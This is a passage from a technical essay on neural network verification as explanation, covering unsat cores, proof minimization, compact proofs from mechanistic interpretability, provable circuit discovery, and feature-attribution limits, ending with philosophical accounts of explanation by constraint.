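The explanation also depends on the interpolation algorithm. The "stronger" algorithm left every feature at its original value, so its formulas described only the patient in question. The "weaker" algorithm relaxed every feature, but its formulas averaged 198 terms on the heart-attack model and more than 67,000 on the digits.

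### Shortening the proof itself

A core shortens the list of constraints, but the proof that they contradict each other may still contain lemmas it doesn't need. This happens because a verifier records lemmas during its search, before it is clear which ones it will use. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac and colleagues remove the unneeded lemmas in two steps.

For each case, the program starts at the final contradiction and finds the lemmas that supplied the bounds in its Farkas calculation, then the lemmas used to prove those, and so on. It can delete any lemma that this search never reaches.

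The other step replaces some of the improved bounds with the original, weaker ones. The program can do this when the result of a Farkas calculation is well below 0, because it only has to be below 0. In the running example's case x1 ≥ 0, removing the lemma about the second unit would raise the result from −0.5 to 0.5, so the program has to keep it. If the ban had started at 2.1, the result would have been −1.1 with the lemma and −0.1 without it, so the program could have removed it. The lemma would be unnecessary then because interval arithmetic alone shows that y never exceeds 2.

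Isac and colleagues tested the method on six sets of problems. The version that takes the whole proof into account reduced proof size by 37% to 82%. It added 7% to 20% to the verification time on five of the sets and slightly reduced the time on the sixth. On the aircraft networks, the average proof shrank from about 302,000 vectors to 53,000, and the time to check it fell from 66 seconds to 8.

Smaller proofs also use less memory. With a limit of 16 gigabytes, the original program ran out of memory on 57 of the 180 aircraft queries and proved 82 properties. Tracing the lemmas, without using the margins, eliminated the memory failures and raised the number of proved properties to 107. Going from 302,000 vectors to 53,000 makes little difference to a human reader, though, because 53,000 are still too many to read.

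### Reusing cores when the network changes

A compressed network needs its own proof, but the cores from the original can help find it. Li and Li use cores made of unit states. When their verifier reaches a contradiction after deciding that certain units are active or inactive, it removes any decisions that aren't needed to produce the contradiction. If one inactive unit is enough to produce it, the verifier can skip every other case in which that unit is inactive. PICID shortens its search in a similar way.

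After compression, the verifier first tests whether each old core is still contradictory with the new weights. If it is, that part of the search is finished. If not, the verifier searches the affected cases again. The new proof therefore never relies on an old core that no longer holds.

Li and Li tested this on aircraft networks with rounded weights. At least 90% of the old cores remained valid in every proof they examined, and verification was about 14 times faster on average than with their own basic solver. That solver used conventional linear programming, so the result doesn't show how much the method would speed up a leading verifier.

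Removing connections invalidated more cores than rounding the weights did. When small digit-recognition networks lost 20% of their connections, fewer than a fifth of the old cores survived in about one case in six. Reusing the cores still made verification about nine times faster on average than starting afresh, but in three cases it was much slower. If nearly all cores still hold after rounding, the explanations they provide don't depend on the exact values of the weights.

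### How to read a core

The constraints missing from a core show how far the result generalizes. In the running example, an engineer can extend the range of x2 without a new proof. If the core for an aircraft property contained no limit on the intruder's speed, the ban would hold at any speed. All the missing constraints can be dropped together, as long as every constraint in the core remains. If the core contains no input limits, the network cannot give the banned output for any input. The averaged token vector is an example, because its three weights are enough to prove the ban for every prompt.

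If a core includes neither the network nor the banned output, the proof is empty. An earlier example added the mistaken requirement x1 ≥ 2 to the three-unit network and banned outputs of 0 or more. Its only minimal core is the contradictory pair x1 ≥ 2 and x1 ≤ 1.

The mistake is easier to miss with the original ban on outputs of 1.5 or more. If the deletion algorithm tests x1 ≥ 2 first, it finds that the remaining constraints are still contradictory, drops the faulty limit, and returns the ordinary core. That core gives a proof for the original region, but it omits the faulty limit, so the error in the specification doesn't show. To catch such errors, the algorithm should test the banned output first.

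The core also depends on how the engineer writes the constraints. If the third unit appears as a single constraint, f3 = ReLU(x2), the core has to keep all of it. If the engineer splits it into separate inequalities, the core needs only f3 ≥ 0, which shows that the ban would still hold if any other non-negative quantity replaced the third unit.

Bounds that the verifier has derived can make a core misleading. Suppose the query also lists f1 ≤ 1 and f2 ≤ 1, which follow from the limits on x1. Either the limits or the derived bounds are enough for the contradiction, so the deletion algorithm may drop the limits and keep the derived bounds. The core would seem to show that the ban holds for every x1, although x1 = 1.5 breaks it. Before computing a core, the engineer should remove derived bounds or trace them back to the inputs.

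Labbaf and colleagues observed a similar effect with equivalent formulas. In their example, 2x1 + x3 ≥ 7 and x3 = 1 together mean the same as x1 ≥ 3 and x3 = 1, but the two versions differ if the reduction drops x3 = 1. On the heart-attack model, two equivalent ways of writing the explanations started with about 62 terms each, but their minimal cores averaged 9.4 and 17.4 terms.

Finally, a short core may have a very long proof. The aircraft networks have five inputs, so a core can contain at most ten lower and upper limits on them. Even after minimization, the proofs that such conditions rule out the banned outputs average 53,000 vectors. The core lists the conditions that matter but does not explain why the network cannot produce the banned outputs under them. In the running example, y stays below 1.5 mainly because the first two units are never active together, but a list of the limits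 on x1 and the banned output leaves this out.

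## Relating the proof to the network's internal mechanism

Understanding why a network never produces a banned behavior requires looking at what its units compute. Some researchers take a finished proof and look for the units that matter most in it. Others first work out how the network computes its outputs, then use that understanding to construct a proof.

### Finding the units that matter in a proof

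In *Interpreting Robustness Proofs of Deep Neural Networks*, Banerjee, Singh and Singh (2024) introduced ProFIt, a method that starts from a proof made with bound propagation. Such a proof may contain thousands of ranges. ProFIt uses only the ranges from the last hidden layer, because the network's scores are weighted sums of that layer's outputs. It then searches for a small set of units whose ranges are enough to prove the property.

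The method first ranks the units by how much each could affect the result:

priority = |c| · max(|l|, |u|)

Here l and u are the lower and upper ends of the unit's range. The proof has to show that some quantity, such as the score for "cat" minus the score for "dog", can't go below 0, and c is the unit's weight in that quantity. A unit with low priority can't change the quantity by much, so the proof probably doesn't need it.

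The search then works by halving:

1. Keep the half of the candidates with the highest priority, and disconnect the rest by setting their outgoing weights to 0.
2. If the verifier can still prove the property, discard the disconnected units for good.
3. If it can't, keep the high-priority half permanently and search the other half in the same way.

With 1,000 units, this takes about ten rounds. Banerjee and colleagues proved 459 robustness properties on an ordinary network for handwritten digits, with each pixel allowed to change by 0.02. An average of 1.96 units was enough, compared with 5.25 when they ranked the units by gradient and 20.31 when they ordered them randomly. For an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, the average was 11.12.

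To see what a unit responds to, the team calculated how the middle of its range shifts as each pixel is allowed to change more, and displayed the result as an image. In networks with ordinary training, the top unit often depended on the background as well as the digit or object. With certified training, it ignored most of the background but also parts of the object. The top unit was the same for different verifiers in more than 95% of cases, so the pattern seems to come from the network rather than the verifier.

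A correct proof of a true property can therefore depend on features that a person would call spurious. These features may not be spurious in an explanation of why the label can't change. VeriX also kept background pixels, some of which may be needed to rule out other digits.

ProFIt's small sets also show less than an unsat core does. Leaving a constraint out of a core lets the value it limited vary freely, whereas ProFIt sets a removed unit's contribution to 0, which changes the network. If only the third unit of the running example stays connected, the output is −ReLU(x2), which never exceeds 0, so that unit counts as sufficient by itself, as does each of the other two. None of these single-unit sets shows the actual reason the network cannot produce the behavior, which is that the first two units are never active together.

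### From a mechanism to a proof

The hand check of the running example relied on a mechanism: its first two units together compute the absolute value of x1. In those terms, the proof takes one line:

y = |x1| − ReLU(x2) ≤ 1

The proof needs no case splits or multipliers. The observation about the two units describes how the network produces its outputs, so it is part of a positive explanation. The negative explanation follows from it almost immediately.

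Training rarely produces such neat weights. Suppose the network were y = ReLU(1.02·x1) + ReLU(−0.97·x1) − ReLU(x2). The first two units would only approximate |x1|. Their sum exceeds |x1| by at most 0.02, so y is at most 1.02, still far below 1.5. This proof combines a bound for an idealized network with a limit on how much the real network can differ from it.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried this approach on trained models in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer a network into an algorithm that people can understand. A compact proof uses that understanding to prove a property of the model in fewer steps than running the model on every input would take.

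The team trained 151 small transformers, the type of network used in language models, to output the largest of four integers between 0 and 63. Each model had one layer with one attention head, a component that determines how much each position in the input contributes to the output. The models averaged 99.92% accuracy.

The theorems give a lower bound on accuracy. The proofs establish this bound by showing, for particular inputs, that no wrong number can get the highest score. A bound of 95% therefore means that on at least 95% of the inputs, the model cannot give a wrong answer.

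Each proof combines a program that calculates a number from the model's weights with a mathematical argument that, for any weights, this number never exceeds the model's true accuracy. Most of a proof's length comes from running the program, so the team measured length by counting arithmetic operations.

### Three ways to prove the same thing

The brute-force proof runs the model on all 64^4 sequences, almost 17 million. It gives the exact accuracy but no understanding, and it quickly becomes impossible as inputs get longer.

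A shorter proof relies on attention taking a weighted average of its inputs. It tests only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. The team proved that, because of the averaging, if the model is right on all the related simple sequences, it is also right on a sequence with more different numbers. For example, the result for (10, 20, 41, 5) follows from results for simpler sequences such as (10, 10, 41, 5) and (20, 20, 41, 5).

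The shortest proofs also use what the team learned about the trained weights. The head gives more attention to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so if the two largest numbers are 40 and 41, 41 gets about 77% of the attention. The number in the last position has little effect on this pattern. The proof can therefore group all numbers well below the largest and assume the most harmful of them is present.

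| Proof strategy | Approximate operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Test sequences with up to three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without an averaging step | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Group the small numbers and approximate two components | 2 million | 28.3% |

The averaging step reduces the error from minimizing parts of a score separately. Suppose a score has the form f(a, b) + g(b, c), and checking every combination of a, b and c would take too long. Minimizing f and g separately is faster, but the two minima may occur at different values of b. Interval arithmetic has the same problem. If g depends mostly on b, the program can move the average of g over c into the first term. The remainder of g then varies little, so minimizing it separately loosens the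 bound only slightly.

The shorter proofs generally gave weaker bounds. A proof has to use the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out, which the team calls "pessimal ablation". Among proofs of the same type, the bound tended to be better for models whose attention scores more closely followed the simple pattern in the explanation.

### Errors that add up

Every approximation leaves an error, and a proof has to allow for all the errors adding up in the wrong direction. Suppose a hundred components each contribute an error between −0.1 and 0.1. If the errors were independent and spread evenly over that range, they would mostly cancel, and the total would typically be about 0.6. But the worst case is 10, and the proof must allow for that unless there is a known reason it can't happen.

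Gross and colleagues separately approximated the matrices that produce the attention scores. Each approximation was good, but the bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy bound useless. They call such errors structureless and suspect that in many cases there is no short explanation of why they don't build up.

Depth makes the problem worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives a formula for how the error bound ε grows from layer to layer:

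ε_l ≤ K_l · ε_(l−1) + t_l

K_l limits how much layer l can stretch a difference between two inputs, and t_l is the new error added at that layer. If K is 2 in every layer, an initial error of 0.01 can grow to about 10 after ten layers, even if no layer adds new error.

### Testing explanations by trying to prove something with them

The attention-only models had no layers of ReLU units, which are harder to summarize. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied such a layer in a model that adds two numbers modulo 59, like hours on a clock with 59 hours. They found that its 512 units approximate an integral:

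∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(k(a + b − c))

The integral runs from −π to π, and k is one of a few frequencies the model uses. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum, so the correct answer gets a high score. Each unit acts like one rectangle under the curve.

This interpretation bounds the error without running the model on any of the 3,481 pairs of numbers. The relevant curve has a slope of at most 2, which limits how far off each rectangle can be, and adding up these limits takes one pass over the units. For the nonlinear part of the calculation, the proven bound on the error was 48% to 70% of the integral's average size, depending on the frequency, while the actual errors were 3% to 5%. The bound is loose because rectangles that are too high partly cancel those that are too low, and the team knew no efficient way to account for this.

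Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used proofs to compare rival explanations in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. Their networks learned to combine two rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 such rearrangements, which gives 14,400 possible input pairs. Earlier researchers had proposed different accounts of how such networks work. Wu and colleagues developed a more complete one, based on the symmetries of sets of vectors in the weights.

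They build an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly. They calculate how far the right answer's score is above every other score in that network, and bound how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealized ones. Wherever the lead is larger than that bound, the real network must also be right. Because of the symmetry, one run of the idealized network covers every pair.

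The team tested this on 100 trained networks. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running the network on every pair, and gave a lower bound on accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks. For about half, the bound was 0%. Many of these networks did not match the explanation, for example because they lacked some of the expected units. A proof based on an earlier explanation gave a bound of 0% for all 100 networks, although standard experiments that alter parts of the network had not shown that explanation to be wrong.

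A successful proof is strong evidence for an explanation, because the program must give a valid bound whatever explanation it receives. A bad explanation can only weaken the bound, like a bad choice of slopes in bound propagation. A failed proof is only weak evidence against an explanation, because the person who turned the explanation into a proof may have made some steps too pessimistic.

### Circuits that provably match the network

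Writing such proofs by hand requires a detailed understanding of each model. Circuit discovery is a more automatic way to look for a mechanism. A circuit is a subset of a network's components that reproduces some behavior when the rest are switched off or held at fixed values. Researchers usually test whether a circuit matches the network by trying sample inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a verifier instead, and offer three kinds of guarantee:

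- **Inputs:** the circuit's output stays within a tolerance δ of the network's output for every input in a region.
- **Replacement values:** the outputs also stay close when the components outside the circuit take any values they could have for inputs in a region.
- **Size:** the circuit is minimal, in one of several senses.

To check the first guarantee, the team places the network and a copy of the circuit side by side and gives them the same input. They then query whether any allowed input makes the two outputs differ by more than δ. An UNSAT result means no input in the region does.

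The team ran α,β-CROWN on networks for handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 photographs, traffic signs and TaxiNet, a set of images for guiding a taxiing aircraft. A circuit was a set of units for the digits and a set of image filters for the others. These are the results for the first guarantee, with all other components set to 0:

| Images | Average size, sampling | Average size, proof | Sampled circuits that held throughout the region | Time per circuit, proof |
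|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 2,971 seconds |
| Digits | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 612 seconds |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 991 seconds |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 180 seconds |

The circuits found with proofs all held throughout the region. Sampling took less than a second, but most of the circuits it found failed somewhere near the images on which they had passed. The second guarantee held for between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with the usual replacement values.

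The search removes one component at a time, like the deletion algorithm for unsat cores, but one pass may not find a minimal circuit. Suppose a network outputs 1 when an odd number of its three components output 1, and the components compute x2, x1 and x1. Removing any single component changes the output, but the two copies of x1 cancel, so removing both leaves it unchanged. Hadad and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the regions, one pass does find a minimal circuit if every test requires both the input guarantee and the replacement guarantee.

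They also prove that a smallest circuit is a smallest set of components that overlaps every "blocking set", meaning a group of components from which every matching circuit must include at least one. In some runs, they used this to show that the circuit was as small as possible. The "Why?" and "Why Not?" explanations of Ignatiev and colleagues overlap in much the same way.

Finding the smallest circuit is hard in general. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that many versions of the problem are NP-hard or harder. The problem remains hard even for shallow networks, and many versions are also hard to approximate. An easier goal is to find a circuit with at least one component whose removal would make it fail, even if other components are unnecessary. A binary search can find such a circuit with few tests.

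A circuit that closely matches the network can help prove a ban. If the circuit's output is always within δ of the network's and provably stays below 1.5 − δ, the network's output must stay below 1.5. However, proving a ban may not require a close match. In the running example, a circuit made of the first two units, with the third set to 0, outputs |x1|. This can differ from the network's output by as much as 1, so the circuit describes the network's behavior poorly. It still proves the ban, because the third unit can only lower the output. A search for small negative explanations could therefore require only that the circuit's output is never below the network's.

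### Attempts on language models

*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that compact proofs and provable circuit discovery still work only on small models. Several researchers have tried to prove narrower claims about parts of language models.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, examined two attention heads in GPT-2 that earlier researchers had identified as detecting repeated words. When every entry of the input vectors could change by up to 0.0005, they proved that one head kept the same main target on all 60 test sentences, and the other on only one. At 0.002, they could not prove this for either head. The team estimates that changes of 0.001 to 0.002 cover only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so these proofs don't cover replacing even a single word. The results for deeper layers are weaker than proofs because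 they rely on sampled estimates of some errors.

Many descriptions of language models use features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to express the model's internal values as combinations of a few patterns that people can label. A proof that uses these features has to account for the difference between the autoencoder's reconstruction and the model's actual values. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured this difference in GPT-2 on regions around sentences with synonyms substituted. The difference grew in later layers, and attacks showed that the growth was real and not caused by a weakness of the verifier. Training the autoencoder with the verifier's bounds reduced the proved difference by about 90% in one layer.

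Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, modified the language model itself. The task was to close a quotation with the matching mark, single or double. In a model the size of GPT-2, Somani removed the normalization layers, replaced an attention head with a short symbolic program, and retrained only the connections that carry the program's output. The resulting circuit had three connections. A solver proved that the circuit chooses correctly on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list, even if every entry of the final hidden vector changes by up to 0.01.

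The solver's main contribution is proving the claim about infinitely many changes to the hidden vector, since running the circuit on the 1,280 prompts would have been enough to check the claim about those prompts. Somani also tried to extract a circuit for a similar task with brackets, but it matched exactly only when it included all 144 attention heads. Somani concludes that at this scale "we must build the object we can verify". As with certified training, the proof then applies to the modified model and doesn't explain the original.

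### What automated provers can and cannot remove

*Interactions between crosscoder features* identifies the need to write a proof by hand for each model and task as the main bottleneck for compact proofs. AI systems can now do much of this kind of work. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents received the opening pages of a probability textbook and wrote formal versions of the theorems and proofs in Lean, a theorem prover, without access to earlier formalizations. Lean accepted the proofs, but it can't check whether a formal theorem means the same as the one in the book, so other agents judged that. *AIProver* (2026), a system for formalizing research mathematics, divides the work between Lean and a judge in a similar way.

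This problem should be easier to handle for compact proofs, because every strategy proves a theorem of the same form. The theorem states that, for any weights, the lower bound the program computes never exceeds the model's true accuracy. A person can check that statement once. An AI prover could then try thousands of strategies, compared with the 102 that Gross and colleagues created, and Lean would reject any with a faulty argument. To prove that a model cannot produce a banned output, the theorem would instead state that if the program returns "true", no allowed input leads to such an output.

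A prover is less likely to solve the problem of accumulating errors. *Interactions between crosscoder features* already gives a general recipe for turning a crosscoder into a proof, which avoids writing the proof by hand. A crosscoder is like a sparse autoencoder, but it uses one set of features for many layers at once. On small language models trained on children's stories, the errors were too large for the recipe to prove anything useful about a whole model, though it gave meaningful bounds for single layers of ReLU-type units. Some of the looseness comes from crude steps in the recipe, such as replacing ReLU(x) with the absolute value of x, and a good prover might improve these.

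But if a network avoids a banned output only because thousands of small errors happen to cancel, there may be no short proof. The argument about NP and coNP gives reason to think that some true bans have no short proof in any format, and better provers can't change that. Nobody knows how often trained networks rely on this kind of cancellation. When there is no short proof, the options are to accept a very long one, settle for a heuristic estimate, or change the network as Somani did.

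When there is a short reason, the certificate can include it. For the network with weights 1.02 and −0.97, the certificate could include the statement that the first two units compute |x1| to within 0.03 and never exceed it by more than 0.02. A checker can confirm this from the two weights. To bound the output, it then needs only the range of x1 and the fact that the third unit can't raise the output. The statement can come from a person, a circuit search or an AI prover, because the checker tests it against the weights. A reader can also see from it why the output never reaches 1.5, which they couldn't see from a list of slopes or Farkas vectors.

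## Judging the certificate as an explanation, against feature attribution

Most people who want to explain a model's output use feature attribution, which gives each input feature a score for how much it contributed. The scores are easy to compute for almost any model, and people often use them to predict what the model would do on other inputs. A certificate also supports such predictions, but only about the banned output.

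### Three ways to score features

The simplest attribution is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each feature moves away from its actual value. Integrated Gradients compares the input x with a chosen baseline b, such as an all-black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line from b to x, then multiplies the average by the distance that each feature moved:

IG_j = (x_j − b_j) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_j (b + α(x − b)) dα

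SHAP borrows from game theory, where Shapley values divide a payoff among players. Let v(S) be the average output when the features in a set S keep their actual values and the others vary as they do in the data. The score of feature j is a weighted average of how much v changes when j joins the set. With n features, it is:

Φ_j = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

In the running example, y = ReLU(x1) + ReLU(−x1) − ReLU(x2), and the ban covers outputs of 1.5 or more. At x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 0.8, the output is −0.3. The methods give these scores, if the data for SHAP are spread evenly over the allowed inputs:

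| Method | Baseline | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | None | +1 | −1 |
| Integrated Gradients | (0, 0) | +0.5 | −0.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | (−1, 0) | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| SHAP | All allowed inputs | 0 | −0.55 |

Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero ranks x2 first, but the certificate uses the limits on x1 and not those on x2. Both are correct because they concern different quantities. The scores divide up the change in output from 0 at (0, 0) to −0.3, and x2 accounts for the larger part of that change. The certificate concerns the highest output on any allowed input, and x2 can never raise the output above what x1 alone produces.

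The other rows contain scores that are easy to misread. SHAP gives x1 a score of 0 because |0.5| equals the average of |x1|, but changing x1 would still change the output. With the baseline (−1, 0), x1 has a negative score, but raising it slightly from 0.5 would raise the output.

Two networks can even have the same scores when only one of them obeys the ban. Suppose somebody adds a fourth unit to the running example:

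y′ = y + 3 · ReLU(x1 − 0.6)

At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, the new network outputs 2.2, which is banned. But the new unit is inactive everywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.8), so both networks have the same output, gradient and Integrated Gradients scores at (0.5, 0.8).

### When attributions are no better than guessing

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that a similar problem affects every method with two common properties, completeness and linearity. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

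Two models with one feature can behave oppositely near an input and still get the same attribution score. Suppose the input is 0.5 and the baseline is 0. Between 0.4 and 0.6, model A outputs x and model B outputs 1 − x, so A rises where B falls. Both output 0.5 at the input. Suppose their graphs bend between 0 and 0.4 so that both also output 0.5 at the baseline. Completeness requires the score to equal the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, which is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for both. A different output at the baseline could give either model any other score without changing its behavior near the input.

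The theorem extends this to any two behaviors near an input. Suppose someone sees only a feature's score and has to decide whether the model behaves in way A or way B as that feature changes. Let p_A be their chance of being right on the least favorable model that behaves in way A, and define p_B in the same way. Then:

p_A + p_B ≤ 1

A coin flip also reaches 1, with a chance of 1/2 for each behavior, and so does answering "A" every time.

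The proof assumes that the feature can vary continuously in a neighborhood of the input and that the baseline includes values outside that neighborhood. It also assumes that the possible models include piecewise linear functions that match the chosen behavior near the input and vary freely elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size can represent such functions.

The theorem concerns the worst-case model, so trained networks could be easier to interpret. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They used each method's attribution scores to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method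 did well on images.

This kind of mistake may already have occurred in medicine. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility criteria for cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues took near-zero Shapley values to mean that a criterion had no effect on survival. The values alone cannot support that conclusion, though it may still be true.

The theorem leaves several ways to learn about a model. All the methods recover a linear model exactly, and the gradient is reliable for small enough changes. Knowledge about the data or the training may rule out the models on which attribution fails. One can also run the model on many nearby inputs instead of using attribution scores. In one example with ten features, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect an output change of more than 1% with over 90% probability, if the output never changes faster than the input.

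These runs may miss a change, whereas a verifier could prove that no such change exists. Bilodeau and colleagues advise defining the question precisely before choosing a method, which leads naturally to a certificate.

### How much an explanation narrows down the model

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) measures what a person learns about a model from an explanation. It starts with the functions the model could be and keeps those that give the observed output. It then keeps only those that would also receive the same explanation. The explanation is informative if this last step leaves a less complex set.

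Their measure, Rademacher complexity, shows how well functions in a set F can match random labels σ_i, each +1 or −1, at m sampled inputs:

Rad(F) = E[ max over f in F of (1/m) Σ σ_i · f(x_i) ]

Suppose the outputs lie between −5 and 5, and the functions can otherwise take any values at the sampled inputs. The best-matching function outputs 5 for each +1 and −5 for each −1, so the complexity is 5. Learning the gradient at one input leaves the complexity at 5, because a smooth function can have that gradient and still take any value in this range at the other sampled inputs. If a certificate shows that the output stays below 1.5 on all allowed inputs, the complexity falls to (1.5 + 5)/2 = 3.25.

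Günther and colleagues proved results of this kind for several popular methods:

| Explanation | Not informative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Differentiable functions in general | Functions with small gradients and little curvature |
| Counterfactual (a changed input that gets another result) | Differentiable functions in general | Functions with a limit on how fast they change |
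| SHAP and anchors | Decision trees in general | Shallow decision trees |

So the methods work when the model is already known to be simple, but people usually want explanations for models that are not. The alternative is to add information to the explanation, such as a guarantee that it holds throughout a region around the input. Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine today's local explanations satisfying Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions.

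### Explanations of single outputs with guarantees

Several researchers have combined attribution with verification. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) introduces ViTaX, which lets the user name a dangerous wrong label. For a stop sign, the user might name a 60 km/h sign, since that mistake is much more dangerous than reading it as a no-passing sign. ViTaX ranks the pixels by how strongly they affect a switch to the named label. It then uses a binary search with a verifier to find how many pixels, counting from the top of the ranking, can all change by up to ε while the named label provably still scores below the original one.

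The result is a negative, "even if" explanation for a single image: even if these pixels change by ε, the network won't score "60 km/h" above "stop". The explanation doesn't rule out a switch to a third label, and it covers only changes to the chosen pixels while the others stay fixed.

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, change the kind of network instead. A neural additive model gives each feature its own small network and adds up the results:

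f(x) = β0 + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + … + fn(xn)

The running example has this form, since its output is the absolute value of x1 minus ReLU(x2). In such a model, one can find the smallest set of features that guarantees a label, while doing so in an ordinary network may require exponentially many verifier calls. The verifier first bounds how much each feature could lower the total. Suppose the total is 5, the label changes below 0, and four features could lower it by 1, 2, 3 and 6. Freeing the first two lowers the total by at most 3, so the label is safe. Freeing the third as well could lower it by 6, so the smallest explanation fixes the last two features. After sorting the features by these amounts, a binary search finds how many can be freed in a logarithmic number of calls.

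People usually interpret additive models by plotting each small network's output at sampled points. Bassan and colleagues show that these plots can mislead by missing a narrow dip between two points that is deep enough to change the label.

Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues, in *Don't Lie to Me!*, compute attribution scores from a verifier's bounds. They bound how far another label's output could exceed the predicted label's when all the features vary, then repeat the calculation with some features fixed at their actual values. The score of those features is how much the bound falls.

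Even verified scores explain something different from the certificate. We can apply the same idea to the maximum output in the running example, which is 1 when every feature is free. Fixing x1 at 0.5 lowers the maximum to 0.5, and fixing x2 at 0.8 lowers it to 0.2, so x2 again ranks first. At an input with x2 = 0, fixing x2 would not lower the maximum, so its score would be 0. The scores depend on the input, whereas the certificate's core is the same for the whole region. Loose bounds can also distort the scores, because the difference between two upper bounds is not itself a bound on the true difference.

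### What attribution does better

Attribution takes much less compute than verification. Computing a gradient takes about one forward and one backward pass through the network, so people can use attribution on models far too large for current verifiers. They also don't have to define a banned behavior first.

Feature attribution also describes what the model did. In the running example, Integrated Gradients shows that x2 pulled the output down to −0.3. The certificate shows only that the output was below 1.5, which would also be true of a network that always outputs 0. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what counted against them, and a proof that the model never approves loans above some amount may not help.

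Attribution is also a good source of hypotheses. If it gives high scores to a watermark on an X-ray, an engineer has a reason to test whether the watermark affects the model's diagnosis. They can alter the watermark and run the model again, or try to prove that no change to it alters the result. ViTaX and VeriX use sensitivity rankings in this way. A poor ranking makes their explanations less useful but not false.

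### Can a proof of impossibility explain anything?

A certificate might explain something about a network even though it doesn't describe what happens on any particular run. Lange argues that some good explanations of physical facts also don't describe what happens on any particular occasion, and his examples include the strawberries and the bridges of Königsberg. Nobody ever walked through Königsberg crossing each of its seven bridges exactly once, because the layout made it impossible. A walker who enters a landmass by one bridge has to leave by another, so every landmass needs an even number of bridges, except perhaps the ones where the walk starts and ends. In Königsberg, all four landmasses had an odd number, since one had five bridges and the others had three each.

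The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Lange calls such cases "explanations by constraint". He contrasts them with causal explanations, such as somebody being ready to shoot anyone who tried to cross.

When we ask why a network never gives a banned output, we take its weights as given, just as we take the layout of the bridges as given in the question about them. The certificate doesn't explain why training produced those weights, which is a separate question with a causal answer.

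Craver and Povich object in *The Directionality of Distinctively Mathematical Explanations* that Lange's account also admits bad explanations. For example, one could answer the question of why Mary doesn't have 23 strawberries by saying that she divided her strawberries equally among three children, and 23 is not divisible by three. This argument is valid and uses the same mathematical fact as Lange's, but it only gives a reason to believe that she doesn't have 23, whereas the number she picked or bought would explain why she doesn't.

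Certificates are open to this objection too. A certificate shows that three claims can't all be true: that the network has certain weights, that the input is within its limits, and that the output is banned. Any two of the claims rule out the remaining one, so a reader can use the same proof in three ways:

- If the weights are right and the input is within its limits, the output is not banned.
- If the weights are right and a banned output has occurred, the input was outside its limits.
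- If the input was within its limits and a banned output has occurred, the running network doesn't have those weights.

An engineer investigating an accident could use all three, but only the first is an explanation, while the others are evidence about what went wrong. A Farkas vector doesn't distinguish explanation from evidence, because its multipliers only show that the constraints conflict.

Lange replied that the facts about the situation are understood to be part of the task or arrangement in question in a genuine explanation, but not in the reversed versions. *Modality and constitution in distinctively mathematical explanations* (2020) finds this reply unsatisfactory because it relies on the notion of what is "understood to be constitutive". Craver and Povich had already asked how context is supposed to settle which facts are part of the task or arrangement. Someone could ask why the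 shoelace that Terry untied contains no such knot, which makes the untying part of the question.

The dispute matters less for neural networks than for Lange's general theory, because everyone agrees that a network computes its output from the input and the weights, not the other way around. Craver and Povich suggest that mathematical constraints and natural facts are two aspects of the same explanation, which describes a certificate well. The proof shows that the output is impossible, and the order of computation shows which fact explains which.

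### Proofs that explain and proofs that only check

Even a proof in the right direction may not explain why the result is true. Mathematicians face the same problem. In *Explanatory Proofs and Grounding in Mathematics* (2025), Lange defends the view that only some proofs explain why a theorem holds.

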